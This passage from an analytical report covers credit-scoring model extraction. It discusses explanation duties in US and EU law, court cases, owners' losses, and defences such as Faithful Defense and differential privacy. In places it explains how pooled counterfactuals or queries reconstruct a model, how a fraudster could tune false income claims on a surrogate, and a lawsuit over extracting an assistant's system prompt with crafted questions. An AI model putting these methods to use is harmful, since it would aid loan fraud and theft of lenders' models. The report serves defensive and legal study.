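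The score often comes from a bureau or a developer such as FICO, so it reveals something about their model but little about the lender's. The file also lists accounts and payments, while the model uses characteristics calculated from them, such as the share of available credit in use, so someone copying the model would have to work out those calculations too. The legal definition of a credit score includes some scores that lenders develop themselves, but it excludes mortgage ratings that also depend on factors such as the down payment.

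### What happened to the CFPB's circulars

The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) said that a lender must give specific reasons for refusing an applicant, even when its model is so complex that the lender can't tell exactly what those reasons are. Circular 2023-03 covered the proper use of the sample forms.

The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance*. They were among 67 documents it withdrew that day. America's Credit Unions' *Withdrawn! Sixty-Seven Pieces of Guidance Withdrawn by the CFPB* quotes the agency's statement that the withdrawal is "not necessarily final", but the CFPB does not intend to enforce or rely on them in the meantime.

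The withdrawal did not change the duty to give reasons, which comes from ECOA and Regulation B. Appendix C still contains the warning against ticking the closest reason. The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC, 2025) explains how lawyers can still use the withdrawn guidance in consumer lawsuits. A lender that uses a neural network therefore still has to find out why it refused someone. It may use SHAP or a similar method internally, but it doesn't have to disclose the numbers.

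The CFPB then amended Regulation B itself, effective 21 July 2026. According to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, the new rule removes liability for policies that have a discriminatory effect without discriminatory intent, narrows the ban on discouraging applicants, and restricts credit programmes for disadvantaged groups. None of these changes concerns the statement of reasons. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) reports that the National Urban League and an association of community developers in Massachusetts sued over the changes on 29 October 2026.

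Colorado will require more from 1 January 2027, when banks there must show customers all the data that an AI system used to refuse them a loan or a new account, according to *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026). The state's new rules also cover loan servicing and debt collection (PYMNTS, *Colorado's AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection*, 2026). Disclosing the data doesn't reveal the model's weights, but it could give people who pool their results the inputs that the OpenSCHUFA volunteers probably lacked.

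### The European right to an explanation

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects. Its preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. Under Article 22, a company may make such a decision only if a contract requires it, a law authorises it or the person has explicitly consented. If the company relies on a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention and contest the decision.

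Article 15 entitles people to see the personal data a company holds about them and, for automated decisions, to receive "meaningful information about the logic involved". They have to ask for this information, but the article does not restrict it to people who were refused, so an approved borrower could ask too. This matters for attacks such as DualCF and the Tree Reconstruction Attack, which need explanations of approvals. However, a court might not make a lender explain what would have led it to refuse an approved borrower.

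In the SCHUFA case (C-634/21), the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in December 2023 that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to make or end a contract. A credit bureau therefore still has a duty to explain such a score even when the lender makes the final decision. Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* notes that the ruling left open how much information the bureau must give.

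### A €10 phone contract and a secret formula

The Court of Justice of the European Union answered this question in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a case about a phone contract in Austria. A mobile operator refused a customer, known as CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had found her not creditworthy. The data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the logic of the assessment. Dun & Bradstreet challenged the order, arguing that a trade secret meant it did not have to say more.

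CK had learned little from what the company told her. It said it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", and the information it sent showed very good credit standing, although the actual assessment had led to her being refused. An Austrian federal court ruled against the company in 2019, but the City of Vienna declined to enforce the judgment. CK then went to the Vienna administrative court, which appointed an expert to determine what the company had to disclose.

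The expert's list would have been very useful to someone trying to copy the model. It included the mathematical formula, CK's personal data, the value each factor received in her case, and the exact intervals within which different data received the same value. For a banded scorecard, this could amount to the whole model. The expert also wanted a list of scores from the six months before and after CK's, so that CK could check the company's answers. If that list had included other people's data, it would have made a good training set for a surrogate.

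The Court of Justice took a different approach in February 2025. It held that people have a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the company actually applied to their data. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is sufficient. Companies must provide this explanation even if their model is complex. The Court also quoted official guidelines under which companies do not necessarily have to disclose the full algorithm.

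The Court suggested that, for credit profiles like CK's, the Vienna court could find it sufficient to tell her how far a variation in her data would have led to a different result, which is close to a counterfactual. The Court didn't require the closest counterfactual or specify a distance measure or a number of decimal places. The press release on the judgment, the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), says only that such information "could in particular be appropriate".

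Taylor Wessing's *ECJ on scoring* (2025) reads the judgment more broadly, saying companies must provide detailed information on "the data and formulas". This is hard to reconcile with the Court's reasoning about formulas. But the company would have to explain why its actual assessment differed from the result it gave CK.

### How a court weighs a trade secret

Under EU law, a trade secret is information that people in the field don't generally know and can't readily obtain. It must also be valuable because it is secret, and its owner must have taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. A scoring formula can meet these conditions. datenschutz notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring* reports that Dun & Bradstreet claimed secrecy for its calculation logic and exact data sources in particular.

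Austrian law generally denied people access to their data if this would endanger a business or trade secret. The Court ruled that the GDPR does not allow such a general exclusion. A company that claims secrecy must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the person's interest in access against the company's interest in secrecy and decides how much the person may see. The person may be given all or part of the information, but the need to protect secrets should not lead to all of it being withheld. *Balancing access and trade secrets in automated credit-scoring* (Antunes, 2025) concludes that laws and practices that treat trade secrets as an automatic shield need revising.

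Showing a formula to an authority is much less risky than sending it to the applicant, because the authority's staff have a duty of professional secrecy. The Vienna court also pointed to EU rules for trade secret lawsuits, which let judges restrict access to documents and hearings and remove secret passages from published judgments.

Under this procedure, a judge considers one person's request at a time, which is a weakness if people pool their explanations. The judge may reasonably decide that one counterfactual reveals almost nothing about a model with 20 inputs. But if the model is linear, 20 people could reconstruct it by pooling exact counterfactuals. The judgment does not discuss this problem.

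### Credit scoring under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act classifies systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, except those used to detect financial fraud. Companies that build or use high-risk systems must meet additional requirements, which were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* reports that an amending law postponing these requirements took effect on 27 July. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives the new date as 2 December 2027. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* adds that the amendment also clarifies the Act's grace period for systems that reach the market before the requirements apply.

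Article 86 gives people a separate right to a clear explanation from the lender of the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. The right applies only if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Unlike the GDPR right, it also covers decisions that a loan officer makes with the help of a high-risk system. It applies only to the extent that EU law does not already provide the same right. It does not require the lender to provide weights, attributions or counterfactuals.

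It is less clear when people can start to rely on Article 86. The article is outside the chapter on high-risk systems, so the postponement may not cover it, and it may have applied since 2 August 2026. But it uses that chapter's classification of systems as high-risk, so it may have no effect until the classification applies. Someone whom a lender refuses in December 2026 therefore has a stronger claim under the GDPR, at least if the decision was fully automated.

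### Two notices for the same refusal

A reason-code notice to the toy applicant, with an income of 4 and a debt of 3, could be very short:

> We are unable to approve your application. Our principal reasons are your total debt and your income.

The standard form offers "Excessive obligations in relation to income", but the toy scorecard subtracts the same points for debt whatever the applicant's income, so a careful lender would write its own reason. A counterfactual notice might instead read:

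> We are unable to approve your application. With your debt of 3, we would have approved it if your income had been at least 5.67.

From the first notice, a copier who knows the applicant's details learns that the lender refuses people at (4, 3) and considers income and debt. The second also gives a point on the decision boundary. The table compares these notices with other explanations the lender might send:

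| What the lender discloses | What the copier learns | Explanations needed to find the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons only | which inputs mattered | no fixed number |
| Exact log-odds as a score | one equation per applicant | 3, and the cut-off |
| Income needed for approval | one boundary point | 2, for people with different debts |
| Closest approved applicant, by straight-line distance | a boundary point and the slope | 1 |
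| Formula, values and intervals | the whole model | 1 |

US law requires the explanation in the first row and sometimes a version of the second. The Court's suggestion resembles the third, while the Vienna expert wanted the fifth. No regime requires the fourth, which is the kind of counterfactual that most of the extraction experiments used.

A European lender could also give less precise explanations. Suppose it rounds the required income up to the next whole number, telling the applicant at (4, 3) that 6 would have been enough and one at (4, 2) that 5 would. A line through (6, 3) and (5, 2) has the wrong slope, but it still gives the same decision as the toy scorecard on 96% of the square, compared with 74% for refusing everyone. Vaguer advice, such as "a considerably higher income", would reveal much less, but it might not tell people enough about how large a change they needed.

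### Do the duties threaten secrecy?

Lenders have some reason to worry, especially in Europe, because an explanation can meet the legal test for clarity and still be very useful to someone copying the model. For a linear model, the explanation that the Court considers easy to understand is also one of the most revealing. The Court rejected giving applicants a formula, which would reveal the model immediately, but mainly because it would not help them, not because it would reveal too much.

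The opposite view, that the required content is too coarse to matter, is convincing when applied to the reasons US lenders must give applicants. Those reasons omit amounts and often directions, and lenders can choose them in different ways. In experiments by Magara and colleagues, even a complete SHAP ranking did not, on average, help a copier choose better queries. Some critics think applicants already learn too little. The advocacy group Better Markets complained in November 2026 that a US bank regulator's AI framework fails to address the fair-lending risks of algorithms refusing credit without clear reasons, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026).

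This view is also mostly right about the minimum European law requires. A lender can describe the main factors in words or give an approximate change that would have led to approval. Even an exact counterfactual reveals much less about a banded scorecard than about a linear model on raw inputs.

National courts could still order lenders to disclose more than a counterfactual. The Court of Justice said that a counterfactual could be sufficient for CK, but left the decision to the court in Vienna, whose expert had asked for the value that each factor received in CK's case. If a court ordered a lender to disclose those values, applicants would receive numerical attributions, which the GDPR never mentions.

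## What does the owner of a copied credit model lose, and what can it do in court?

The owner of a copied credit model still has the original, so the loss depends on what the copier does with the copy. A score developer could lose licence fees. A lender could lose good customers, or attract applicants who have learned how to pass. But the copier doesn't get the data needed to use the copy or keep it up to date. In court, the owner has the strongest case if the copier broke a contract or deceived someone, because trade-secret law generally allows reverse engineering.

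### Licence fees

FICO's accounts show how much a scoring formula can earn. FICO reported $475.0 million in revenue from scores for January to March 2026, up from $304.5 million the quarter before and $297.0 million a year earlier. Ehsan (2026), in *FICO Just Stopped Giving Guidance as It Rewrites Mortgage Pricing*, attributes most of the recent growth to higher prices for mortgage lenders. In the quarter that FICO reported on 4 November, its revenue from new mortgages rose 72% although volumes fell by a high single-digit percentage, so it collected over 80% more per score. In 2026, lenders could pay $10 per score, or $4.95 per score plus $33 for each loan they went on to make.

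A lender that needs 100,000 scores a year would pay FICO $1 million at the $10 price. A surrogate could in theory save it the whole amount. But TransUnion, one of the three big US credit bureaus, is holding the price of VantageScore at $0.99 until the end of 2028, so the lender could legally save $901,000 by switching. A surrogate would save at most $99,000 more than that.

Mortgage lenders also can't use any score they like, because many of them sell their loans to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two government-backed companies that decide which scores to accept. Their regulator, the Federal Housing Finance Agency (FHFA), opened this market to VantageScore in July 2025. On 28 September 2026, it announced that both companies would put VantageScore into the same pricing table as FICO's score. FICO's shares fell 26.5% the next day, a loss of about $4.8 billion based on the number of shares implied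 by its November market value. FICO lost this value without anyone copying its formula, because investors were reacting to a rival that the main buyers of mortgages would accept. No surrogate has that acceptance. Ehsan adds that FICO's chief executive, Will Lansing, had seen no significant loss of volume so far.

The clearest evidence that automated queries can reduce an owner's sales comes from life insurance. Compulife sells software that produces quotes from its encrypted database of insurance rates. Competitors collected between 3 million and 43.5 million quotes from its public website and used them on their own sites. The US appeals court judgment in *Compulife Software, Inc. v. Newman* (Eleventh Circuit, 2024) records that Compulife's revenue then declined, fewer customers sought free trials, and fewer trials turned into subscriptions. The trial court awarded Compulife $184,225.87 in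 compensation and twice that in punitive damages. The competitors used the quotes directly, without a surrogate, but a surrogate of a credit model could compete with the original in the same way.

### A lender's pricing advantage

A lender that builds its own credit model benefits from judging risk better than its rivals, not from licensing the model. It could lose that advantage if a rival copied the model.

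Suppose a lender charges everyone in one price band 10% interest, although its model predicts annual losses that range evenly from 1% to 5% of the amount lent, with an average of 3%. A rival with a copy of the model offers 9% to everyone whose predicted loss is below 3%. If they all accept, the lender loses half its customers. Losses on the remaining half average 4%, so the lender's average margin in the band falls by one percentage point.

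To do this, the rival needs a surrogate that reproduces the lender's probabilities, since approvals and refusals alone would not show which approved customers are the safest. This kind of loss is also hard to document, because a lender seldom finds out why a customer went elsewhere.

### Applicants who know the rule

The refused toy applicant with an income of 4 and a debt of 3 needs an income of 5.67 to be approved. Someone who knows this can exaggerate by just enough, rather than guess at 10 and risk arousing suspicion. If many applicants exaggerate, claimed income becomes a worse guide to repayment, and the lender has to verify it or rebuild the model. An applicant who responds to the rule by really paying their debt down to 1.75 does no harm, because they then owe less. SCHUFA can probably risk publishing its points partly because most of its data come from companies rather than from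 the people it scores.

A surrogate also lets a fraudster practise without the lender noticing. Each test application to the lender leaves a record, but a fraudster can try a million invented applicants on the surrogate and then send the lender one application. That application may be less likely to succeed than the surrogate's fidelity suggests, because the smallest lies that pass the surrogate put the applicant close to the decision boundary, where surrogates make most of their mistakes. If the surrogate puts the cut-off at 5.4 when the lender's is 5.67, a claimed income of 5.5 fails, so a cautious fraudster would claim more, such as 6.

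The U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Managing Artificial Intelligence-Specific Cybersecurity Risks in the Financial Services Sector* (2024) lists model extraction and evasion as separate threats to financial firms. In evasion, someone chooses an input to get the output they want. The report drew on 42 interviews from late 2023. Most of the financial firms' representatives said, however, that successful attacks so far had mainly used social engineering and false identities.

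The same report describes fraudsters who combine several real people's details into a fictitious borrower, build up a normal-looking credit record, take out large loans and disappear. It cites an estimate that this cost US lenders $6 billion in 2016. None of that evidence involves a copied model, though such a group could use one to learn which parts of the record to build up first.

### What the copier doesn't get

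Someone who copied FICO's formula would still have to buy a credit file for every new applicant, just as a rival using SCHUFA's published points would need people's data. The copier also lacks the owner's repayment records, which show whether the model still works. Suppose defaults rise in a recession, and the toy lender changes its constant from −5 to −7. A surrogate that had matched every decision now agrees with the lender on 96% of inputs drawn evenly from the square. All its errors are approvals, and the lender would now refuse 15% of the people the surrogate approves. The copier can recover the new rule with more queries, but only after the owner has changed it. Without any repayment records, it can't work out the change itself. A rival lender can use its own borrowers' records to recalibrate the surrogate, at least for people like them.

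A large bank would also have difficulty fully validating a surrogate. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) describes sound validation as covering a model's design, assumptions, choice of data and testing. A copier can test a surrogate, but can't explain why the original developer chose certain inputs or left others out, or answer a bank's questions about the development data. This makes a stolen model hard to sell openly to the customers who pay most for credit models.

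### When 5,000 decisions differ

Suppose a rival lender obtains a surrogate with 95% fidelity and uses it on 100,000 applications. The surrogate and the target agree on 95,000 and differ on 5,000. If each repaid loan earns \$500 and each default costs \$4,000, a group of loans breaks even at a default rate of 11.1%. The cost of the 5,000 differences depends on who those applicants are:

| How the surrogate differs from the target | Default rate in this group | Result per loan | Effect on the rival's profit |
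|---|---|---|---|
| approves people just below the cut-off | 12% | −\$40 | −\$0.2 million |
| approves people with a recent bankruptcy | 40% | −\$1,300 | −\$6.5 million |
| refuses safe borrowers | 2% | \$410 forgone | −\$2.05 million |
| approves reliable people whom the target wrongly refuses | 5% | \$275 | +\$1.4 million |

If the target approves 60,000 of the applicants and 4% of them default, a rival that follows it exactly would earn \$19.2 million. Errors just below the cut-off reduce that by 1%, while missing the rule about bankruptcies reduces it by a third. The last row is possible because the target can be wrong about who will repay. The rival can't tell from the fidelity figure which of these surrogates it has, and might not find out until the loans go bad.

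### What bank supervisors expect of the owner

For 15 years, US banks followed supervisory guidance on managing the risks of their models, known as SR 11-7. The Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced it with SR 26-2 on 17 April 2026. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) also rescinded the agency's 1997 examination guidance on credit-scoring models.

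SR 26-2 is mainly for banks with more than \$30 billion in assets. It covers statistical models and AI models that are neither generative nor agentic, so it applies to scorecards, boosted trees and neural networks that score loan applicants. Under the guidance, banks should normally validate a model before its first use, compare its predictions with actual outcomes, monitor it, and consider recalibrating or rebuilding it when its performance deteriorates. The guidance is not enforceable, and regulators will not criticise a bank just for departing from it, but they can act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law.

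The guidance does not mention extraction or theft. It defines model risk as the potential for financial harm from decisions based on a model's output, and copying a model doesn't change its output. A bank could therefore follow every recommendation and still leave its scoring service open to unlimited queries. KPMG (2026) notes that the agencies plan to ask for information on AI models, including generative and agentic ones, so they may address the subject later.

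The Federal Reserve accepts that a vendor may withhold its code, data or method from a bank that buys its model, but still expects the bank to understand the model's design and check its performance. To do this, the bank may need to send the model many test inputs and compare it with other models. This can look very much like extraction, so a vendor that wants to forbid copying needs a contract that still allows validation.

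Other US documents mention the threat but impose no duties. FS-ISAC, through which financial firms share security information, includes model theft in its guide to the risks of generative AI, *Adversarial AI Frameworks* (2024). The Treasury's February 2026 risk-management framework for AI in finance is also voluntary, although ZwillGen expects examiners and contract negotiators to refer to it (*U.S. Treasury Department Publishes AI Guidance for Financial Services*, 2026).

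From December 2027, Article 15 of the EU's AI Act will call for credit-scoring systems to have appropriate measures against "confidentiality attacks", which could include extraction.

### When is reverse engineering allowed?

A US owner can sue under the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 or a similar state law, and EU countries have their own laws based on Directive 2016/943. To win, the owner must show that its model is a trade secret and that the copier acquired, used or disclosed it unlawfully.

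Working out a secret from a product is usually lawful. The US act excludes reverse engineering and independent derivation from its definition of "improper means". The US Supreme Court had already distinguished reverse engineering from improper means in *Kewanee Oil v. Bicron* (1974), which is listed as a precedent in Midpage's *Compulife Software Inc. v. Moses Newman* (2020). The EU directive lets people study and test a product that is on the market or lawfully in their possession, unless they have a legally valid duty not to.

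Under the US act, improper means include theft, bribery, misrepresentation and breach of a duty of secrecy. Whether someone can lawfully copy a linear model with 23 inputs from 24 answers could therefore depend on how they got the answers. Refused applicants who pool honest explanations have probably done nothing improper. Someone who invents 24 applicants has misrepresented who is asking for a loan. An employee usually has a duty of secrecy, and a bureau's business customer may have accepted one in its contract.

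A rival can also be liable for using a surrogate that someone else built. Under the Florida law applied in *Compulife*, misappropriation includes using a trade secret without consent when the user has reason to know that it came from someone who obtained it improperly.

### What the Compulife ruling means for automated queries

Compulife let anyone request unlimited quotes from its website, which had no user agreement at the time (Proskauer, 2024). The competitors argued that quotes available to everyone could not be secret.

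The Eleventh Circuit had rejected that argument in 2020, in its first ruling on the case. According to Justia's *Compulife Software Inc. v. Newman* (2020), the court sent the trade-secret and copyright claims back for new findings. Compulife won the trade-secret claim at the second trial, and the Eleventh Circuit upheld that result in August 2024. It held that the collection of rates could be secret even if individual quotes were not, because a person could hardly gather that many quotes by hand.

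The court acknowledged that much of the modern internet relies on scraping (collecting web data automatically), and it didn't ban automated queries. It objected to these competitors' method, because they had copied the order of Compulife's code so that they could extract millions of quotes. It compared this to a 1970 case in which photographers flew over a chemical plant under construction to learn a secret process. The court in that case found the photographers' methods improper even though they had not trespassed.

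McCarthy (2020), in *A Closer Look at a Troubling Anti-Scraping Ruling from Spring*, criticised the first ruling for expanding liability after two other appeals courts had limited it under a federal anti-hacking law. The criticism has some force for credit models, because if conduct can be improper without breaking any other law, a researcher or auditor who queries a public service can't easily tell what is allowed.

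A lender might struggle to use the Compulife ruling against someone who copied its model with few queries. Compulife's competitors took millions of entries from a secret database, whereas someone copying a credit model receives a few answers and infers the formula. Volume was central to the court's reasoning, but a person could type 24 queries into a website in an afternoon. Explanations that reduce the number of queries could therefore weaken the owner's legal case as well as the model's secrecy. The copier could also argue that a formula anyone can work out from a few letters was never much of a secret, although deception would still count against the copier however few queries were made.

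### Newer cases about extracting AI systems

Recent US lawsuits over AI extraction have not settled whether it is legal. OpenEvidence, which offers an AI assistant to doctors, sued its competitor Pathway Medical in February 2025. It alleged that Pathway had used specially written questions to make the assistant reveal its system prompt, the hidden instructions that guide its answers. According to JD Supra, Pathway replied that questioning a public interface was lawful reverse engineering.

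OpenEvidence then dropped its trade-secret and copyright claims but kept its claim for breach of contract. The law firm Steptoe calls the decision unfortunate because it left the question of improper means unresolved. In October 2025, OpenEvidence withdrew the whole case after the telehealth company Doximity bought Pathway, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Drops Pathway Trade-Secrets Suit After Acquisition* (2025). OpenEvidence planned to pursue the allegations in a separate suit against Doximity.

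OpenEvidence settled a third suit, against Veracity Health, but Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Settles AI Prompt-Hack Suit Against Veracity Health* (2025) does not give the terms. Doximity asked the court to dismiss the case against it (Law360, *OpenEvidence Inc. v. Doximity, Inc. et al*) and was still fighting the case in November 2025.

The legal terms "improper" and "readily ascertainable" make such cases hard to predict. Their meanings can depend on the context, the law professor Eric Goldman says in Bloomberg Law's *Trade Secrets Law Is Awkward Fit in AI Prompt-Hacking Lawsuit*. Readily ascertainable information can't be a trade secret, and Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026) treats it as unsettled whether information drawn out of AI systems is readily ascertainable.

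Copying a credit model is more like distillation, or training one AI model on another's answers, than like extracting a system prompt. An assistant can repeat its system prompt word for word, but a credit model's weights usually have to be inferred. Some legal scholars think distillation violates the Defend Trade Secrets Act, but Beck Reed Riden's *The New York Times Features Sarah Tishler’s Analysis of Legal Gray Areas* quotes the newspaper's report that courts have not explicitly decided this.

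### Contract, copyright and patents

Suing a customer for breach of contract is simpler, because the owner doesn't have to prove that the formula is a trade secret. A credit bureau's contract can forbid business customers to reverse-engineer a score, train a competing model on it or send more than a set number of queries. But the contract generally binds only the customer who agreed to it, and a lender can't use its terms to avoid its legal duty to explain why it refused credit.

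Proving that a rival used a surrogate may be harder than proving that somebody sent too many queries, because two lenders with similar borrowers can lawfully and independently build models that agree on most applicants. Compulife could point to its own quotes on its competitors' websites, but a lender normally can't see a rival's model. It would need query records, a witness or evidence that the rival's model repeats the unusual mistakes of its own. If it succeeds, an order to stop using the surrogate may be worth more than compensation, since to be compensated the lender would have to show which losses the copying caused.

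Copyright is poorly suited to this kind of copying because it protects how a program is written, while a surrogate imitates what the program does. Even direct copying of code does not always infringe copyright. Compulife said that its competitors had copied 84% of its code, but the trial court found that only 27 of 347 lines (about 8%) were both copied and protected. The Eleventh Circuit sent that claim back because the trial court had not considered whether copyright protected the arrangement of the code as a whole.

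A patent can stop a rival from using an invention, even if the rival reverse-engineered it or came up with it independently. But the owner has to publish how the invention works, so it can't stay secret. Patents on scoring formulas are also hard to get. US courts have taken a strict view of abstract financial methods since *Alice v. CLS Bank* (2014), and European law does not allow patents on mathematical or business methods as such.

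## Which defences slow extraction, and what do they cost the applicant?

Most defences against extraction also make the explanation vaguer or less reliable for the applicant, and researchers have tested few of them against a copier who adapts. Rounding the figures in an explanation and recommending a change to only one input both slow the exact copying of a linear model at little loss to the applicant, but neither stops it. Monitoring works best against copiers who need thousands of queries, but explanations can reduce that number to a handful.

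### True explanations that cover few people

*Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent* (Zhong, Chen and Rudin, 2025) proposes a defence called Faithful Defense for models made of rules. Such a model rejects any applicant who meets all the conditions of at least one rule.

Suppose a lender refuses applicants with an income below 3, and also those with both a debt above 6 and a recent missed payment. An applicant with an income of 2 asks why the lender refused them. The simplest true answer is "your income is below 3", but a copier who sees it learns the decision for everyone with an income below 3. Faithful Defense adds other conditions that this applicant meets, so that the explanation covers fewer people. The longer explanation is still true, because anyone who meets all of its conditions has an income below 3 and would be refused.

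If $r$ is the rule and the lender may add up to $l$ conditions, it looks for the explanation $e$ that solves

$$\min_{e\supseteq r}\ \#\{i : x_i \text{ meets every condition in } e\}\quad\text{subject to}\quad |e|\le |r|+l,$$

where the $x_i$ are the people in the lender's training data. Suppose ten of them have an income below 3, and the lender may add two conditions:

| Condition the applicant meets | People it excludes |
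|---|---|
| debt above 5 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 |
| rents their home | 1, 2, 3, 7 |
| credit file under two years old | 4, 5, 6, 8, 9 |

This is a maximum-coverage problem, which means choosing a fixed number of sets that together contain as many items as possible. The best pair here is renting and the short credit file, which together exclude nine of the ten people. The lender would write, "We refused you because your income is below 3, you rent your home and your credit file is less than two years old." A faster, greedy method starts with debt above 5, the condition that excludes the most people, and then adds the short credit file, for a total of eight. The greedy method always excludes at least 63% as many people as the best choice, and in the experiments it usually took less than a tenth of a second.

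Zhong and colleagues tested the defence on HELOC, German Credit and a set of 480 loan applications from Kaggle. The copier had 2,000 queries and tried three ways of choosing them: random inputs that no earlier explanation covered, inputs picked by an active-learning algorithm, and inputs changed just enough to fall outside the latest explanation. The surrogate also used the explanations directly, rejecting any applicant who matched one.

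On HELOC and German Credit, surrogates usually made more errors under Faithful Defense than when the lender quoted the whole rule or added conditions at random. In some tests, they did about as badly as surrogates trained without explanations. The difference was less clear on the Kaggle data. LIME sometimes protected the model slightly better after the first 1,000 queries, but its explanations were often false. A lender who applied them as rules would have refused 20% of the HELOC test applicants whom the model approved.

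A copier who can invent applicants may be able to undo Faithful Defense, which limits how many explanations the copier can collect by reusing an old one whenever it fits a new query. If the copier keeps the income at 2 and changes everything else, the old explanation no longer fits. The new one shares only the income condition with it, so two queries reveal the rule. The experiments didn't include a copier who compared explanations this way, although one strategy counted how often each input appeared.

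The applicant may reasonably but wrongly conclude that buying a home or waiting two years would help. Zhong and colleagues would tell applicants that there may be other reasons for the refusal, but they do not aim to provide recourse (advice on how to get approved). They argue that people often can't change the relevant inputs, that the law doesn't require recourse, and that such advice reveals which inputs the model uses.

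The added conditions may also conflict with the American rule that reasons must relate to factors the model scored, since this model ignores home ownership. Zhong and colleagues answer that a lender could split the income rule into one for renters and one for everyone else, without changing any decision, and then quote one of the two. Their argument is logically sound, but a regulator might still object to a reason that never affects the outcome.

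The paper also explains how to convert a simple banded scorecard into rules, but the explanations can become long. The earlier example model has ten inputs, each worth 0 to 9 points, and approves anyone with at least 45. Any five unrestricted inputs could supply those 45 points, so a rule that guarantees refusal must restrict at least six. The explanation would need at least six conditions before the lender added any, and the CFPB considers more than four reasons unlikely to help the applicant.

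### Private counterfactuals

Ezzeddine and colleagues tested a defence against their own attack. They used differential privacy to train the neural network that produces the counterfactuals. This limits how much any one person's record can affect the result by capping each record's influence during training and adding random noise.

The results on Give Me Some Credit show both the protection and its cost:

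| | Ordinary counterfactuals | Private counterfactuals |
|---|---|---|
| Fidelity of the surrogate after 50 to 200 queries | 83–87% | 60–75% |
| Average rise in the probability of the desired outcome | 0.24 | 0.12 |
| Distance from realistic data (lower is better) | 8.6 | 15.7 |

Across all budgets, the same attack reached 57 to 79% without counterfactuals and 60 to 83% with private ones, so the defence removed most of the advantage counterfactuals gave the copier. On the house-price data, private counterfactuals were sometimes worse for the copier than none.

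The private counterfactuals were also worse as advice. Suppose the lender requires a 50% chance of repaying and an applicant has a 30% chance, according to the model. An average ordinary counterfactual would raise this to 54%, enough for approval, while an average private one would raise it only to 42%. The private counterfactuals required smaller changes, which would normally make them easier to follow, but that is little use to someone who is refused again. They also looked no more realistic than the random inputs the copier had sent, which scored 15.6. Ezzeddine and colleagues count this as a success, because the service no longer turns random inputs into realistic applicants. They measured quality only on random inputs, so the advice might be better for real people.

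The copier in these tests didn't adapt. It could have submitted each counterfactual as a new query to check whether the lender approved it, or ignored the counterfactuals and searched for the decision boundary using decisions alone.

### Why private training leaves the model easy to copy

A lender can also train the credit model itself with differential privacy. A training method $M$ is differentially private if, for any two data sets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one record and any set of outcomes $S$,

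$$\Pr[M(D)\in S]\le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in S]+\delta.$$

With $\varepsilon=0.1$ and a negligible $\delta$, adding or removing one borrower from the training data makes training at most about 11% more likely to produce any particular model. Someone who sees the model therefore learns little about whether that borrower was in the data.

The guarantee doesn't limit what people can learn about the model. Suppose private training changes the toy scorecard's weights from 3 and −4 to 2.9 and −4.1. Someone can still recover the new weights from one gradient and its probability, and build a surrogate that matches every decision the lender makes. Oksuz and colleagues make the same distinction in their review, and add that private training doesn't protect applicants from having their details reconstructed from their SHAP values, because their records were never in the training data.

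Private training can still slow the copying of more complicated models. *A Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning Framework for Edge Intelligence* (2026) reports that private training lowers the target's accuracy and smooths its decision boundary, and that a surrogate with a fixed query budget then matches the target less closely. A less accurate model also refuses more applicants who would have repaid. Oksuz and colleagues cite Pawelczyk and colleagues' warning that private training may move the boundary and make recourse harder to act on.

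### Noise on attributions and decisions

Adding noise to attributions has done little to stop copying. *Explanation-based data-free model extraction attacks* (Yan, Hou and colleagues, 2023) reports that, in image experiments, altering the explanations changed the surrogate's accuracy by only 0.49 percentage points on SVHN and 0.65 on CIFAR-10. The altered explanations evidently still contained most of the information needed to train the surrogate.

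On a linear scorecard, noise can harm the applicant more than the copier. Suppose the lender adds a random number between −1 and 1 to each SHAP value. A copier who compares two applicants 10 units apart on every input can still estimate each weight to within 0.2, and more closely by averaging repeated queries. The applicant at (4, 3), whose true values are −3 for income and −4 for debt, sees only one noisy pair. One time in eight, the noise makes income look like the bigger problem, and the applicant works on it first instead of debt.

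Other defences add noise to the decision itself. *A Framework for Understanding Model Extraction Attack and Defense* (2022) describes a "boundary differentially private layer", which randomly reverses some decisions for inputs close to the boundary. In tests on the Adult and mushroom data, the layer reversed these decisions with a probability of 0.48, which made them almost random. *Monitoring-based Differential Privacy Mechanism Against Query-Flooding Parameter Duplication Attack* (2020) notes that extraction could still come close to 90% when the copier sent many queries. The survey *I Know What You Trained Last Summer* (2022) reports that a later version adds monitoring.

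If a lender adds noise to a linear model's decisions near the boundary, a copier can still find the boundary. Decisions outside the noisy zone remain reliable, so the copier can locate the zone's edges and, if the zone is equally wide on both sides of the boundary, take the line midway between them. The lender, however, would refuse nearly half of the borderline applicants who should have passed and approve nearly half of those who should have failed. It also couldn't give the wrongly refused applicants an accurate reason, because they would have been refused by chance.

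### Coarser answers and simpler advice

A lender can also give less detailed explanations. The least detailed option is reason codes alone, from which applicants learn which problems to work on but not how far they are from approval.

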